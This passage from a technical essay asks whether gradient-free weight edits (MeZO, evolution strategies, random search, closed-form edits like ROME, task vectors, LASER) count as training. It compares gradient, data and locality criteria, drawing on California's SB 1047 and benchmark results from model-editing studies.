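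*Addax* (2024) gives a less favourable account of MeZO, saying that it converges more slowly than backpropagation and ends with a worse model. It calls MeZO's estimates "zeroth-order gradients". *AdaMeZO* (2026), which adds Adam-style updates without their usual extra memory, similarly treats them as unbiased gradient estimates when ε is small. These methods replace the backward pass with a noisy substitute, and their developers don't regard them as gradient-free in any deep sense.

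MeZO can also optimise accuracy directly, which makes the gradient criterion less clear. Accuracy changes in jumps, when an answer flips from wrong to right, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation gives no direction for an update. Malladi and colleagues still used MeZO to raise a small model's accuracy on a sentiment test from 79.0% to 92.7%. This can work because an estimate made with a finite ε can detect jumps that the true gradient does not reflect.

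Malladi and colleagues note that a program can compute the slope along z exactly, without a backward pass, by applying the chain rule from input to output during the forward pass. Repeating this for enough directions gives the exact gradient. If training means backpropagation, this method doesn't count as training, although it computes the same gradient.

Evolution strategies, case C, start from a different idea but arrive at nearly the same formula. The program makes n copies of the network with random changes σεᵢ, gives each a score Fᵢ, and moves the weights by α/(nσ) × ΣFᵢεᵢ, so changes that score well count for more. For the four copies in the SPSA example, W ± 0.01 × (1, 1) and W ± 0.01 × (1, −1), with minus the loss as the score, the weighted sum divided by nσ is (21, 28), the negative gradient. With α = 1/25, the update is again (0.84, 1.12).

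*Evolution Strategies at Scale* presents the method as "fundamentally different" from reinforcement learning, and reports its first successful use on all the weights of billion-weight language models. In practice, the random changes are large enough that the method follows the gradient of the average score in a neighbourhood around W, rather than the gradient of the score at W. The average is smooth even when the score itself jumps. This is a real difference, but the method still follows a gradient.

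### Random search around pretrained weights

Guess and check doesn't estimate any slope, so it should count as training without gradients if any method does. Gan and Isola call their version RandOpt.

Gan and Isola's equal-computation comparison, which counted a backward pass as two forward passes, included GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Much of RandOpt's advantage there comes from its majority vote. When Gan and Isola let evolution strategies vote over 50 samples too, the accuracy of a half-billion-weight model on GSM8K rose from 42.6% to 61.2%. In a 3-billion-weight model, correcting the format of answers that were already right accounted for 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's newly correct answers, and solving problems that the model had previously got wrong accounted for 12.3. The gains from GRPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning method, also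 came largely from format. In a separate test on the same model, RandOpt scored 87.1%, GRPO 83.5% and PPO, a related method, 78.0%. But that test allowed each method only one update step, which favours RandOpt because it never takes more than one.

The equivalence claim is about a single ΔW, so the relevant result is that of one changed network, not a vote among 50. The best single guess improved substantially on the original model but fell well short of the vote. To get a good single network, Gan and Isola fine-tuned the original model on the voters' answers by gradient descent. The 3-billion-weight model then scored 84.3%, up from 79.8%. *Iterative RandOpt* repeats the whole cycle four times and reaches 92.9% on GSM8K with a 7-billion-weight model, while evolution strategies level off just below 89% at equal computation. The training step in Iterative RandOpt is a policy-gradient update,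 a common kind of reinforcement learning, so the strongest result from random search also uses gradients.

RandOpt also needs a good starting point. It failed on a language model with about 0.1 billion weights, and it achieved almost nothing when started from untrained weights. So far, the evidence that guessing can improve large language models comes from networks that gradient descent had already trained.

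### Changes read off a forward pass

All the methods so far need someone to supply a target or a score. A prompt can supply the target instead. When a language model reads some worked examples and then a question, attention mixes information from the examples into the vector that reaches each MLP. Suppose the question alone sends a = (3, 4) into a layer with W = (1, 0), so the output is 3. With the examples in front, the vector becomes a' = (10, 4) and the output is 10. One can then ask what change to W would have had the same effect on the question alone. The smallest such change is

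ΔW = W(a' − a)aᵀ/(a·a) = 7 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.84, 1.12)

Here the target came from running the network with the examples in its prompt. Nobody specified the number 10, wrote down a loss or computed a gradient.

Skianis and Likas credit the idea that a prompt induces an implicit low-rank weight update to Dherin and colleagues (2025). The equality is exact only for one question at a time, because both a and the shift change with the question. A permanent edit needs a single ΔW that works for all questions. When Skianis and Likas wrote a rank-one version into a small model, it averaged about 13% over their six tasks, against 89.3% with the examples in the prompt, and got nothing right in translation or arithmetic. A rank-one change found by gradient descent from the same examples reached 88.2%, so the failure wasn't due to the rank. But they tuned only the layer and the scale of the implicit update,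 and later methods that they didn't test may do better. Mazzawi and colleagues (2025) condense the implicit updates into a reusable patch, and Merzin and colleagues (2026) write the shift into the weights in closed form.

The language-model editors in the same study used no gradients but came much closer to fine-tuning. In many cases, they applied the shift only when a detector recognized the prompt's format.

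Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, also removes the language model and uses a fixed program to compute closed-form edits from forward passes. One edit changes a single row of an 8-billion-weight model's output matrix, the row that scores the end-of-reasoning marker. To compute it, the program solves for a direction that separates the model's internal states during repetitive overthinking from those early in a solution and after the answer. With an edit based on eight practice runs on mathematics, the model solved 84.2% of a set of programming problems within a limit of about 1,000 tokens, 14.6 percentage points more than when its reasoning was cut short to leave room for an answer. The 84.2% may reflect a lucky choice of practice runs. Yao tried five subsets, and only three produced edits that passed the program's own checks. Those three averaged 75.4%.

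Yao also proves a limit on such edits. If two inputs arrive at a layer as the same vector (3, 4) but need outputs of 10 and 20, no change to that layer can produce both, and the best compromise under squared error is 15. Only a change earlier in the network can separate the inputs. Gradient descent confined to the same layer has the same limit, so the limit doesn't come from working without gradients. Yao notes that MeZO can in principle avoid it because it changes many layers, though its updates are noisier.

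### The six cases under this criterion

How the criterion classifies the six cases depends on whether an estimate of a gradient counts as a gradient:

| Case | Someone computed an exact gradient | Someone computed or estimated a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A: fine-tuning with Adam | Yes | Yes |
| B: closed-form rewrite of a fact | Yes in ROME; no if the target comes from a forward pass | Same |
| C: evolution strategies | No | Yes |
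| D: adding another model's fine-tuning difference | Yes, but on the other model | Same |
| E: program that changes 257 weights | No | No |
| F: random bit flip | No | No |

The addition in D involves no gradient, but W_B − W₀ is the sum of someone's gradient steps, so a gradient criterion has to specify whether earlier steps count. Counting them closes the saved-file loophole, but there has to be a limit on how far back they count. Gradient descent also produced the language model that wrote the program in E, and if that counts, so does any edit by someone who has consulted a language model.

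The equivalence claim is false in both columns. E is one counterexample, since *WeightCode* excludes both finite differences and backpropagation from its main results. Closed-form edits whose targets come from a forward pass are another.

A defender can reply that such edits amount to gradient steps, as ROME's rewrite turned out to. Meng and colleagues derive their formula by setting a gradient to zero and solving, so the gradient appears in the derivation but not in that part of the program. Skianis and Likas cite work that explains learning from a prompt as gradient descent inside the forward pass, and other work that explains it as ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution. An equation, a gradient step, four scored copies and a prompt have now all produced the same change, (0.84, 1.12).

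But if being expressible as a gradient step is enough, the criterion would count a lucky hardware fault as training, which is the main thing it should exclude. Suppose the bit flip in F raises one weight by 0.5, and the loss was falling in that direction at a rate of 2. The flip is then a gradient step on that weight alone, with step size 0.25. More generally, for any ΔW that points downhill, however someone found it, some preconditioning matrix turns the negative gradient into exactly that ΔW.

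The LessWrong commenter's phrase "or something equivalent to it" can reasonably include SPSA and evolution strategies, which estimate the same quantity that backpropagation computes. It can't include every calculation that happens to give the same ΔW, because it would then put no constraint on what an editor has to compute.

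## Data: examples, statistics, stated rules and selection by score

Under the data criterion, a weight change is training if and only if someone fitted it to data. Fitting means choosing ΔW because the changed network agrees better with some set of observations. The method used to find ΔW doesn't matter, so the division in the two-weight network was training.

Data seems a natural criterion because people usually explain what a network can do by what it learned from. Replacing backpropagation with random guesses also doesn't change whether an edit counts as fine-tuning, as long as the same examples decide the outcome. But the word "data" is loose enough to cover anything from ten thousand labelled pictures to something the editor happens to remember.

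### From labelled examples to remembered facts

Labelled examples are the clearest kind of data. Someone pairs each input with the output they want and fits the weights to the pairs. Case A uses many pairs, and a closed-form edit of a fact uses one.

Unlabelled inputs are nearly as clear a case. Li and colleagues describe test-time adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a network to a new kind of input using only the inputs. Suppose a vision network subtracts a stored average brightness of 3 from every picture, and pictures from a new camera average 5. Replacing the 3 with a 5 can restore the network's accuracy without any labels. This is still a fit in the strict sense, because the average is the number m that minimises the sum of (x − m)² over the pictures, where x is each picture's brightness. Other methods in the family change weights to make the network's predictions more confident,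 which gives them a loss without labels. A criterion that required human labels would also exclude most of the original training of language models, where the target is the next word of the text.

Activation statistics summarise what happens inside a network while it runs on inputs. ROME's matrix C, for example, is used to protect other facts and presumably contains almost no information about the Space Needle. But statistics can also supply the new ability itself. One program reported by Li and colleagues measures how noise in a picture shifts a vision network's internal vectors. It then finds units that are almost idle on clean pictures and rewrites two of them in each of three layers, so that they respond to the shift and subtract it. The values in the new weights come from measurements on sample pictures, so it's hard to deny that the program fitted them to data, although it used labels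 only to choose between finished candidates.

Such measurements can reveal things that are hard to read from the weights. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, the language model in the original work on weight-space programming could not tell from weights alone which of two networks was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter its users. It succeeded when it could inspect their attention patterns, which exist only while a network is running on an input.

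A stated rule is further from the ordinary idea of data. The rule "the output is five times the input" gives w₂ = 5 without any observation. But it determines the correct output for every input, so someone can generate any number of labelled examples from it, as Li and colleagues did with SCAN's grammar. It would be odd to say that fitting a network to those examples uses data but writing the same rule into the weights does not.

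A rule can contain information that the available examples lack. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models received the mechanics of unpublished games and wrote the weights of networks that could play new levels. These weights generalised better than weights trained in the same network on the levels the language models had seen. The paper's explanation is that a game's source specifies things the sample levels don't show. The language models could not have remembered these games, though they surely knew a good deal about games in general.

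Whether another model's weights count as data depends partly on how the word "data" is used. Han and colleagues propose treating trained weights as a "new data modality", and *Position* describes the millions of saved networks as a data resource. Under that usage, adding W_B − W₀ to a network uses data by definition.

Whether an edit uses data is least clear when the editor relies on what it already knows. A person who changes "Seattle" to "Paris" from memory consults no dataset, and neither does a language model that labels a list of inputs from its own knowledge before editing, as in one experiment by Skianis and Likas. But typing a remembered fact into a file creates a dataset with one entry, and saving that file shouldn't change whether the edit uses data.

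*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that the strongest language models could write small working control networks without running them on any inputs, but could not compress a language model without data.

### SB 1047

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model "by exposing it to additional data". California's legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The definition applies to "covered" models, initially those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, and to their derivatives.

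An analysis for the California Senate summarises an earlier version of the bill, which referred to training the model with new data. That wording doesn't help decide what training is. By the time a California Assembly committee analysed the bill, "exposing" had replaced "training".

The final wording gives these results on the six cases, leaving aside that most of the networks in them are far too small for the bill to cover:

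| Case | Does someone adjust the weights by exposing the model to additional data? |
|---|---|
| A: fine-tuning with Adam | Yes |
| B: closed-form rewrite of a fact | Probably; in ROME the model runs on prompts about the edited fact |
| C: evolution strategies | Yes; every changed copy answers the problems that determine its score |
| D: adding another model's fine-tuning difference | Not this model, though someone exposed the other one |
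| E: program that changes 257 weights | Doubtful; the language model received the rule, and the network ran on test commands only so that candidates could get a score |
| F: random bit flip | No |

Whether D and E count as fine-tuning depends largely on how one reads the word "it", because in both cases data reached something other than the network whose weights changed. A strict reader would say that neither is fine-tuning, while a lenient one would count any data that influenced the result.

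The choice between those readings would have had legal consequences. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. If an edit with the same effect didn't count as fine-tuning, it would have produced only a "derivative" of the old model.

The list of derivatives includes copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", but it includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone edits for $1,000 stays on the list if the edit isn't fine-tuning and drops off if it is. The drafters are unlikely to have intended so much to depend on how a $1,000 edit is classified.

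The bill had a second term, "post-training modification", which let it address danger without relying on the data criterion. The term covered changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including giving it tools or removing its safeguards. Developers would have had to test for the risks of all such changes. This seems sensible, since a dangerous new ability is just as dangerous if it was added without data.

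### Data that someone used earlier

Case D comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They call the difference between a fine-tuned model and its starting point a task vector, τ = W_B − W₀, and edit a network by adding a multiple of it:

W' = W + λτ

When λ = 1 and W = W₀, the result is the fine-tuned model W_B, so a data criterion that considered only the last step would also have the saved-file loophole.

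The results show that a task vector contains information about its task. In one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector of the same size in each layer left the share at 4.8%. So the improvement came from the direction of the change, which the model had learned from the comments.

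Task vectors can also stand in for some missing labels. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled ones, Ilharco and colleagues combined three vectors:

τ(Yelp sentiment) = τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

The first vector on the right came from labelled Amazon reviews. The other two came from training to predict words in unlabelled review text. For a small model, the sum gave 89.9% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 88.6% for fine-tuning on Amazon reviews alone and 91.1% for fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. For the largest model, the sum raised accuracy only from 95.0% to 95.1%.

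Ilharco and colleagues present adding task vectors as a way to reuse what models have learned without access to data or further training. But they chose λ using held-out examples, so their edits still used a little data at the end.

Networks that generate weights on request divide the data differently. These generators, also called hypernetworks, usually output a LoRA adapter, which is a change of the form BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 needs about 66,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), an edit has four steps:

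1. A language model with fixed weights reads a document.
2. The generator turns the model's internal vectors into an adapter, in a single forward pass.
3. The program adds the adapter to the same language model.
4. The model answers questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

These steps involve no gradient computation, although the generator was trained with gradients. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), which applies the idea to audio models, trains its generator with the ordinary fine-tuning loss and backpropagates through the generated weights into the generator.

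Several related systems differ in the text they start from. Text-to-LoRA, which *LatentSkill* (2026) describes, starts from a representation of the task, and *SHINE* (2026) maps a longer context to an adapter in one pass. In *vSFT* (2026), a supervisor comments on an agent's work, and a generator repeatedly turns the comments into weight changes while the agent is in use.

When the input is a document, the facts come from newly supplied data, and the ability to write them into weights comes from earlier training. The language model in *Encode Once, Answer Many* reads the document itself, so even the strict reading of SB 1047's definition seems to apply. When the input is only a short description such as "translate English into French", hardly any of the French can come from the description, so the rest has to come from the language model or from the examples that trained the generator.

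To decide how far back to look, we can ask how ΔW would differ if the earlier data had been different. If Ilharco and colleagues had fine-tuned on recipes instead of toxic comments, the task vector would have had a different direction. If the language model in E had been trained on different books, it would probably have written much the same program, because the grammar determines what the program has to do. By this test, D depends on earlier data in nearly the same way as ordinary fine-tuning, while E depends on it only for the editor's skill.

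### Choosing among candidates by score

An editor can also prepare N changed networks without looking at the task, then use data only to choose the one that scores best. As with Gan and Isola's 5,000 guesses, the weights can then gain at most log₂ N bits of information from the scores. That limit is about 10 bits for 1,000 candidates, and doubling the number of candidates raises it by only one bit.

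*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) calls the information that a choice contains about the scores "information usage". It warns that the choice may reflect noise. If 1,000 edits all leave a network with 50% accuracy and someone tests each on 100 new questions, the best will probably score about 66% by luck. The 10 bits in the choice of that edit are then entirely about which questions happened to come up, and the edit will show no gain on others.

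In *Self-WSP* (2026), a language model proposed edits to a copy of itself, and an outer loop kept those that improved the copy's score on practice questions. Only 12% of the valid edits passed, some of them by luck, and the edits the loop kept often hurt the model on other questions.

LASER, a method from 2023, shows how much a few bits can achieve when the candidates are good. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, took one weight matrix of a language model, split it into components of different strength and deleted the weaker ones. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of two components:

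- one of strength 3, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5)
- one of strength 1, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

Deleting the second component leaves 1.5 in every entry. All four weights change, but nobody fits their new values to anything. The only choices are which type of matrix to edit, in which layer, and how many components to keep.

Sharma and colleagues chose the matrix type, layer and degree of reduction by accuracy on a fifth of each dataset and reported results on the rest. One test was to classify the subject of a short biography as a man or a woman. Deleting 99% of the components of one matrix in layer 14 of the model GPT-J raised its accuracy on this test from 70.9% to 97.5%. The search space they list has 2 types of matrix, 28 layers and 7 degrees of reduction, which makes 392 candidates, so specifying one takes 8.6 bits. A few of their reported results use an eighth degree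 that isn't on the list, but including it would keep the total below 9 bits.

So fewer than 9 bits from the labels gave a gain of 26.6 percentage points. The rest of the information required must already have been in the model's weights. Sharma and colleagues studied a different dataset, of general facts, to see why deletion helps. They suggest that the weaker components there often push the output towards common words like "the" or a wrong answer of the right type, and can outweigh the correct one.

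The abstract states that LASER needs "no additional parameters or data". This is true of the deletion itself, but the search for what to delete does need data. For the biography task, it used a fifth of the dataset, or about 7,900 labelled texts. The labels mattered because the best layer differed between tasks. It was layer 18 for sorting biographies by profession and layer 24 for checking factual claims.

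*Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) is a later version that uses fewer examples but brings back gradients. It uses 100 labelled examples to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the strength of each component. A matrix becomes a candidate for deletion if shrinking its weak components would lower the loss. The program then scores the candidates on the same 100 examples. Sreeram and colleagues found that these examples were enough, apparently because most of the adaptation concerns the style of the prompts and answers. They describe the result as adaptation "entirely without fine-tuning". The method counts as training under any data criterion that includes selection, though not under a criterion that requires gradient steps on the weights.

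The log₂ N limit holds only if someone fixes the candidates without using the task. A list can bring in information of its own. Ilharco and colleagues, for instance, tried adding task vectors from 427 public models to their own fine-tuned ones and kept whichever scored best. Picking one of 427 takes under 9 bits, but the chosen vector comes with everything that its own fine-tuning put into it. (The average gain was only half a percentage point.)

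The limit also fails when scores influence the next candidate. In the two-weight network, suppose an editor doesn't know the target but can ask for the squared error. An output of 6 gets a score of 16, so the target is 4 away and must be 10 or 2. The editor tries 10 next and gets a score of 0, which confirms that the target is 10. Choosing between two fixed candidates would have given the editor one bit, but these two scores identified a target that could have been any number.

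The information that scores can carry is still limited, because n scores of b bits each carry at most n × b bits. In the image experiments of Li and colleagues, a session had 8 checks, and each returned two counts over as many as 4,000 pictures. If the language model had fixed its 8 candidates in advance, the checks could have given it at most 3 bits. Because it could revise after each check, they could have given it at most about 207 bits. The actual figure must be much lower, since most of the possible counts would never occur, and the model had also seen labelled pictures directly. In MeZO, each step depends on the data only through a single slope. If the computer stores that slope in 32 bits, 20,000 steps can put at most 80 kilobytes of information about the task into 13 billion weights.

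This makes it hard to draw a line between selection and fitting. Choosing the better of two edits passes one bit of information, and a long series of such choices, each based on the last, is a search that can fit almost anything. Any number of bits above which an edit counts as training would be arbitrary. LASER's result also shows that the number of bits is a poor predictor of the size of the improvement.

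### Information has to come from somewhere

The data criterion is strongest when it ignores the form the data takes. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether a network should answer 10 or 20 to the input 2, and an editor reliably produces a network that gives the right answer. The edited weights then contain one bit of information about the flip, which must have come from some source, such as a label, a stated rule, a score or a hint from another model.

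The general version is a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. If T is the task and S is everything the editor consulted or already knew, then

I(ΔW; T) ≤ I(S; T)

where I(X; Y) is the number of bits that X contains about Y. No procedure for turning S into weights can add information about the task that wasn't in S. A lucky bit flip is the exception that fits the rule. It may improve the network, but it would have been the same flip whatever the task, so it contains no information about the task.

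If "data" means S, then A to E are all training and only F is not. This definition makes the equivalence claim true by definition. For example, if someone installed a skill from one sentence, that sentence would be the data. This is the triviality argument again, with bits in place of "information about the wanted behaviour".

A critic can accept the inequality and still object that counting the bits that end up in the weights hides differences between sources that matter to anyone who wants to change a network. One difference is how hard the information is to obtain. LASER needed about 7,900 labelled biographies to make a choice that carries less than 9 bits of information, while Sreeram and colleagues made similar choices with 100 examples. A task vector may be free to download once someone else has done the fine-tuning, and SCAN's grammar was already public.

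Someone with a rule but no examples can write the rule into the weights, but to fine-tune, they must first turn the rule into examples. That is easy for SCAN but may be hard for a rule that is simple to state and takes a lot of computation to simulate. If nobody has written a fact down, someone must find it out before either method can work.

The inequality supports a weaker demand than the LessWrong commenter's demand for empirical feedback. It requires information about the objective to come from some source, but it doesn't require anyone to run the network and see how it does. The control networks in *WeightBench* worked although the language models that wrote them had never run them. Those networks were small, and how far this extends to large ones is an open question.

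## Locality: how many weights change and how much behaviour changes

Under the locality criterion, a weight change is an edit if it is small and targeted, and training if it is diffuse. People who edit facts in models often think this way, and expect fine-tuning to disrupt more behaviour than it corrects.

An edit can be small because it changes few weights or because it changes few outputs beyond the intended ones. It can easily be small in one sense but not the other.

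### Measuring both kinds of locality

There are at least four measures of locality in the weights:

- Entries: the share of weights that keep their old value, which Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, call update sparsity.
- Rank: how many column-times-row products it takes to write out the change to a matrix.
- Norm: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
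- Layers: how many layers contain a changed weight.

These measures can rank the same edits differently. In a matrix with four rows and four columns, adding 0.01 to every entry changes all 16 weights, but the change has rank one and a norm of 0.04. Adding 0.01 only along the diagonal changes 4 weights and has a norm of 0.02, but its rank is four. Adding 5 to a single entry changes one weight and has rank one, with a norm of 5. ROME's rewrite of one fact in GPT-2 XL also has rank one, yet it alters practically all of the roughly 10 million entries in the matrix.

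Measuring locality in behaviour requires a list of inputs whose outputs should stay the same. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, describe two standard tests. The CounterFact dataset consists of false statements for a model to adopt, for example that Nintendo makes the program TextEdit. The edited model is then tested on a neighbouring fact, such as who makes the Macintosh File System, which counts as preserved if the model still gives "Apple" a higher probability than "Nintendo". The ZsRE dataset consists of questions and answers, and the edited model is tested on whether it answers unrelated questions correctly. This doesn't quite measure preservation, because an edited model can outscore the original by changing wrong answers into right ones, and the unedited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gets only 27.0% of these questions right.

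Researchers also compare scores on general benchmarks before and after the edit, or compute the KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities of the original and edited models differ. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites research in which the loss of earlier abilities correlated with this divergence.

The two-weight network shows that neither kind of locality implies the other. Its output is the input times both weights, so doubling w₁ and halving w₂ changes both weights but leaves every output the same. Raising only w₂ from 3 to 5 changes one weight, but it changes the output for every input except zero.

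In large networks too, the number of changed weights is a poor guide to damage. According to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), a few weights are critical to the OLMo language models, whereas setting the largest weights of Gemma-2-9B to zero did no harm. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), corrupting values in one matrix made a model with 27 billion weights fail every problem in an initial diagnosis. The number of changed weights can be a poor guide even within one experiment. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a language-model agent removed a layer from a small model and tried to repair the rest. One repair changed 88,064 weights and cut the correct answers on one type of problem from 70% to 0%, while another changed 130,560 weights and left 76% correct.

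### Fine-tuning that leaves other behaviour alone

Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts does often disturb old ones. When Gangadhar and Stratos fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact statements, its score on neighbouring facts fell from 83.5% to 36.8%. They then made two changes to the training:

1. The loss counted only the new answer ("Nintendo") and ignored the words of the prompt.
2. The training set included facts that should stay as they were, 20 for each edit, alongside the paraphrased prompts that other editors also use.

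The score on neighbouring facts rose to 72.0%. The overall edit score, which also covers success on the edited prompts and on paraphrases, reached 86.5. MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads many facts over several layers, scored 85.8. On ZsRE, the score was 62.0, compared with 50.8 for MEMIT. ROME remained better at editing a single CounterFact statement at a time, scoring 89.2 against 83.1.

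Gangadhar and Stratos used LoRA adapters in these runs, but they also trained all the weights of the smaller GPT-2 XL. That model scored 74.4% on neighbouring facts, compared with 69.8% after MEMIT and 78.3% with no edits. So training that could change every weight did less damage to neighbouring facts than MEMIT, which changes only a few layers. Restricting which weights are trained can still help. Training only three layers of GPT-J raised the score on neighbouring facts from 72.0% to 80.2%.

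The edit score did not reflect all the damage. A measure of fluency, which drops when a model repeats itself, fell from 622 to 352 in the fine-tuned GPT-J but only to 620 under MEMIT. Adding a loss on ordinary Wikipedia text during fine-tuning raised fluency to 609 and lowered the edit score by 1.7 points. Fine-tuning seems to preserve the behaviour that its training data covers, so the locality of the change in behaviour depends partly on the choice of data.

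Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found another reason why fine-tuning had looked bad in earlier comparisons. Researchers had trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never returned, whereas normal fine-tuning goes through all the examples many times in small batches.

The layer with two weights shows why the order matters. Training it to return 10 for the input (3, 4) gave W = (1.84, 1.12). Suppose a second fact requires the output 5 for the input (4, 3). Training only on the second fact until the layer fits it gives weights of about (0.92, 0.43), and the first input then returns about 4.5 instead of 10. But the weights (−1.43, 3.57) give the correct output for both inputs, and gradient descent finds them if it keeps alternating between the two examples.

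Yang and colleagues saw the same thing with 1,000 ZsRE facts in LLaMA-3-8B. By the time the model had memorised the last fifth of the facts, it answered only about half of the first fifth correctly. Changing the order, while still using one example per step, raised a standard fine-tuning method's success on the edited facts from 75.3% to 99.7%. Larger batches then reduced the damage to general abilities.

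They also tried applying the training at 160 different places in LLaMA-3-8B. Almost any place could store the facts, but some did less harm to other abilities. Their method, LocFT-BF, trains one matrix in most models, which in LLaMA-3-8B is less than 1% of the weights. They rejected training all the weights because it performed poorly and disrupted general abilities. Gangadhar and Stratos had more success training all the weights, but they included facts to preserve in the training set and didn't test general benchmarks.

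The table gives results after 3,000 ZsRE edits. The first number in each cell is the percentage of edited facts the model answered correctly, and the second is its average score on five general benchmarks. AlphaEdit is a closed-form method that confines weight changes to directions that barely affect the facts to be preserved, and UltraEdit is another editor for long sequences of edits.

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
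|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – / 57.3 | – / 44.8 | – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 59.1 |

Across three datasets and three models, LocFT-BF beat the next best method by an average of 33.7 percentage points on the edited facts. It did less well on rephrased prompts in CounterFact, where it scored 11.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and MEMIT scored 40.9%. In their largest test, Yang and colleagues put 100,000 facts into a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights. The model answered 99.8% of the prompts correctly and 57.6% when they were rephrased, and its general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. In tests on smaller models, RLEdit and UltraEdit sharply reduced general ability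 beyond 20,000 edits.

The ICLR 2026 slides for *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, 2026) appear to put the loss of general ability at no more than 0.33% in all settings. The paper's results for LLaMA and Qwen fit this figure, but Mistral lost 2.1 to 3.4 points.

The comparison also favours LocFT-BF, because it can revisit every fact in each round while the other methods must handle edits in the order they arrive. When facts arrive one at a time, Yang and colleagues suggest adding each to a stored collection and fine-tuning on it again, or waiting until there are enough for a small batch. And general benchmarks don't show whether the edits altered neighbouring facts. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning is inherently diffuse.

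### How few weights fine-tuning needs to change

Fine-tuning that is allowed to change every weight sometimes leaves most of them unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In two cases, they repeated the reinforcement learning but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched or outperformed those from the first run on average and had nearly identical weights.

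By another measure, these changes were not at all local. They occurred in nearly every layer, and the changes to individual matrices had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. In contrast, ROME makes a rank-one change in a single layer, but it alters almost every entry of the matrix. Which of the two is more local therefore depends on the measure used.

The count of changed weights also depends on how the computer stores numbers. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% keep the same value in bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which the network runs. The format rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step is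 around 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy in which small changes add up, so about 26 such steps in one direction would change the bfloat16 value.

Miahi and Belilovsky cite a study in which the sparsity disappeared when all training used 32-bit numbers. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes an existing pattern more visible, because reinforcement learning tends not to change the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest components. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the sparsity also falls as training continues. Whether or not rounding causes the sparsity, a classification that changes when someone switches from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers is a poor way to define training.

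One can also count the numbers that training can adjust. Suppose we fix the pattern (3, 4) in advance and train only a multiplier v, so that W' = W + v × (3, 4). With v = 0.28, the change is again (0.84, 1.12), so two weights changed although training adjusted only one number.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, do this on a large scale with a method called TinyLoRA. It trains a short list of numbers that multiply fixed random patterns. These patterns are combined with the strongest components of each matrix, and many matrices can share the same list. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers reached only 83%. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for this model has about 2.5 million trainable numbers, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026).

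It is less clear how much the 13 numbers improved the model. Morris and colleagues give its starting score on GSM8K as 76% in one place and 88.2%, a figure from an earlier study, in another. An average over six mathematics benchmarks may be a better guide. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2 in the earlier study. However, Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems before.

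### What repeated edits do to a model

A single closed-form edit can be very local in behaviour. When Gangadhar and Stratos tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, it kept 75.4% of neighbouring CounterFact answers, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Problems arise when people make many edits in sequence, because thousands of small rank-one changes can add up to a change of any rank with a large norm.

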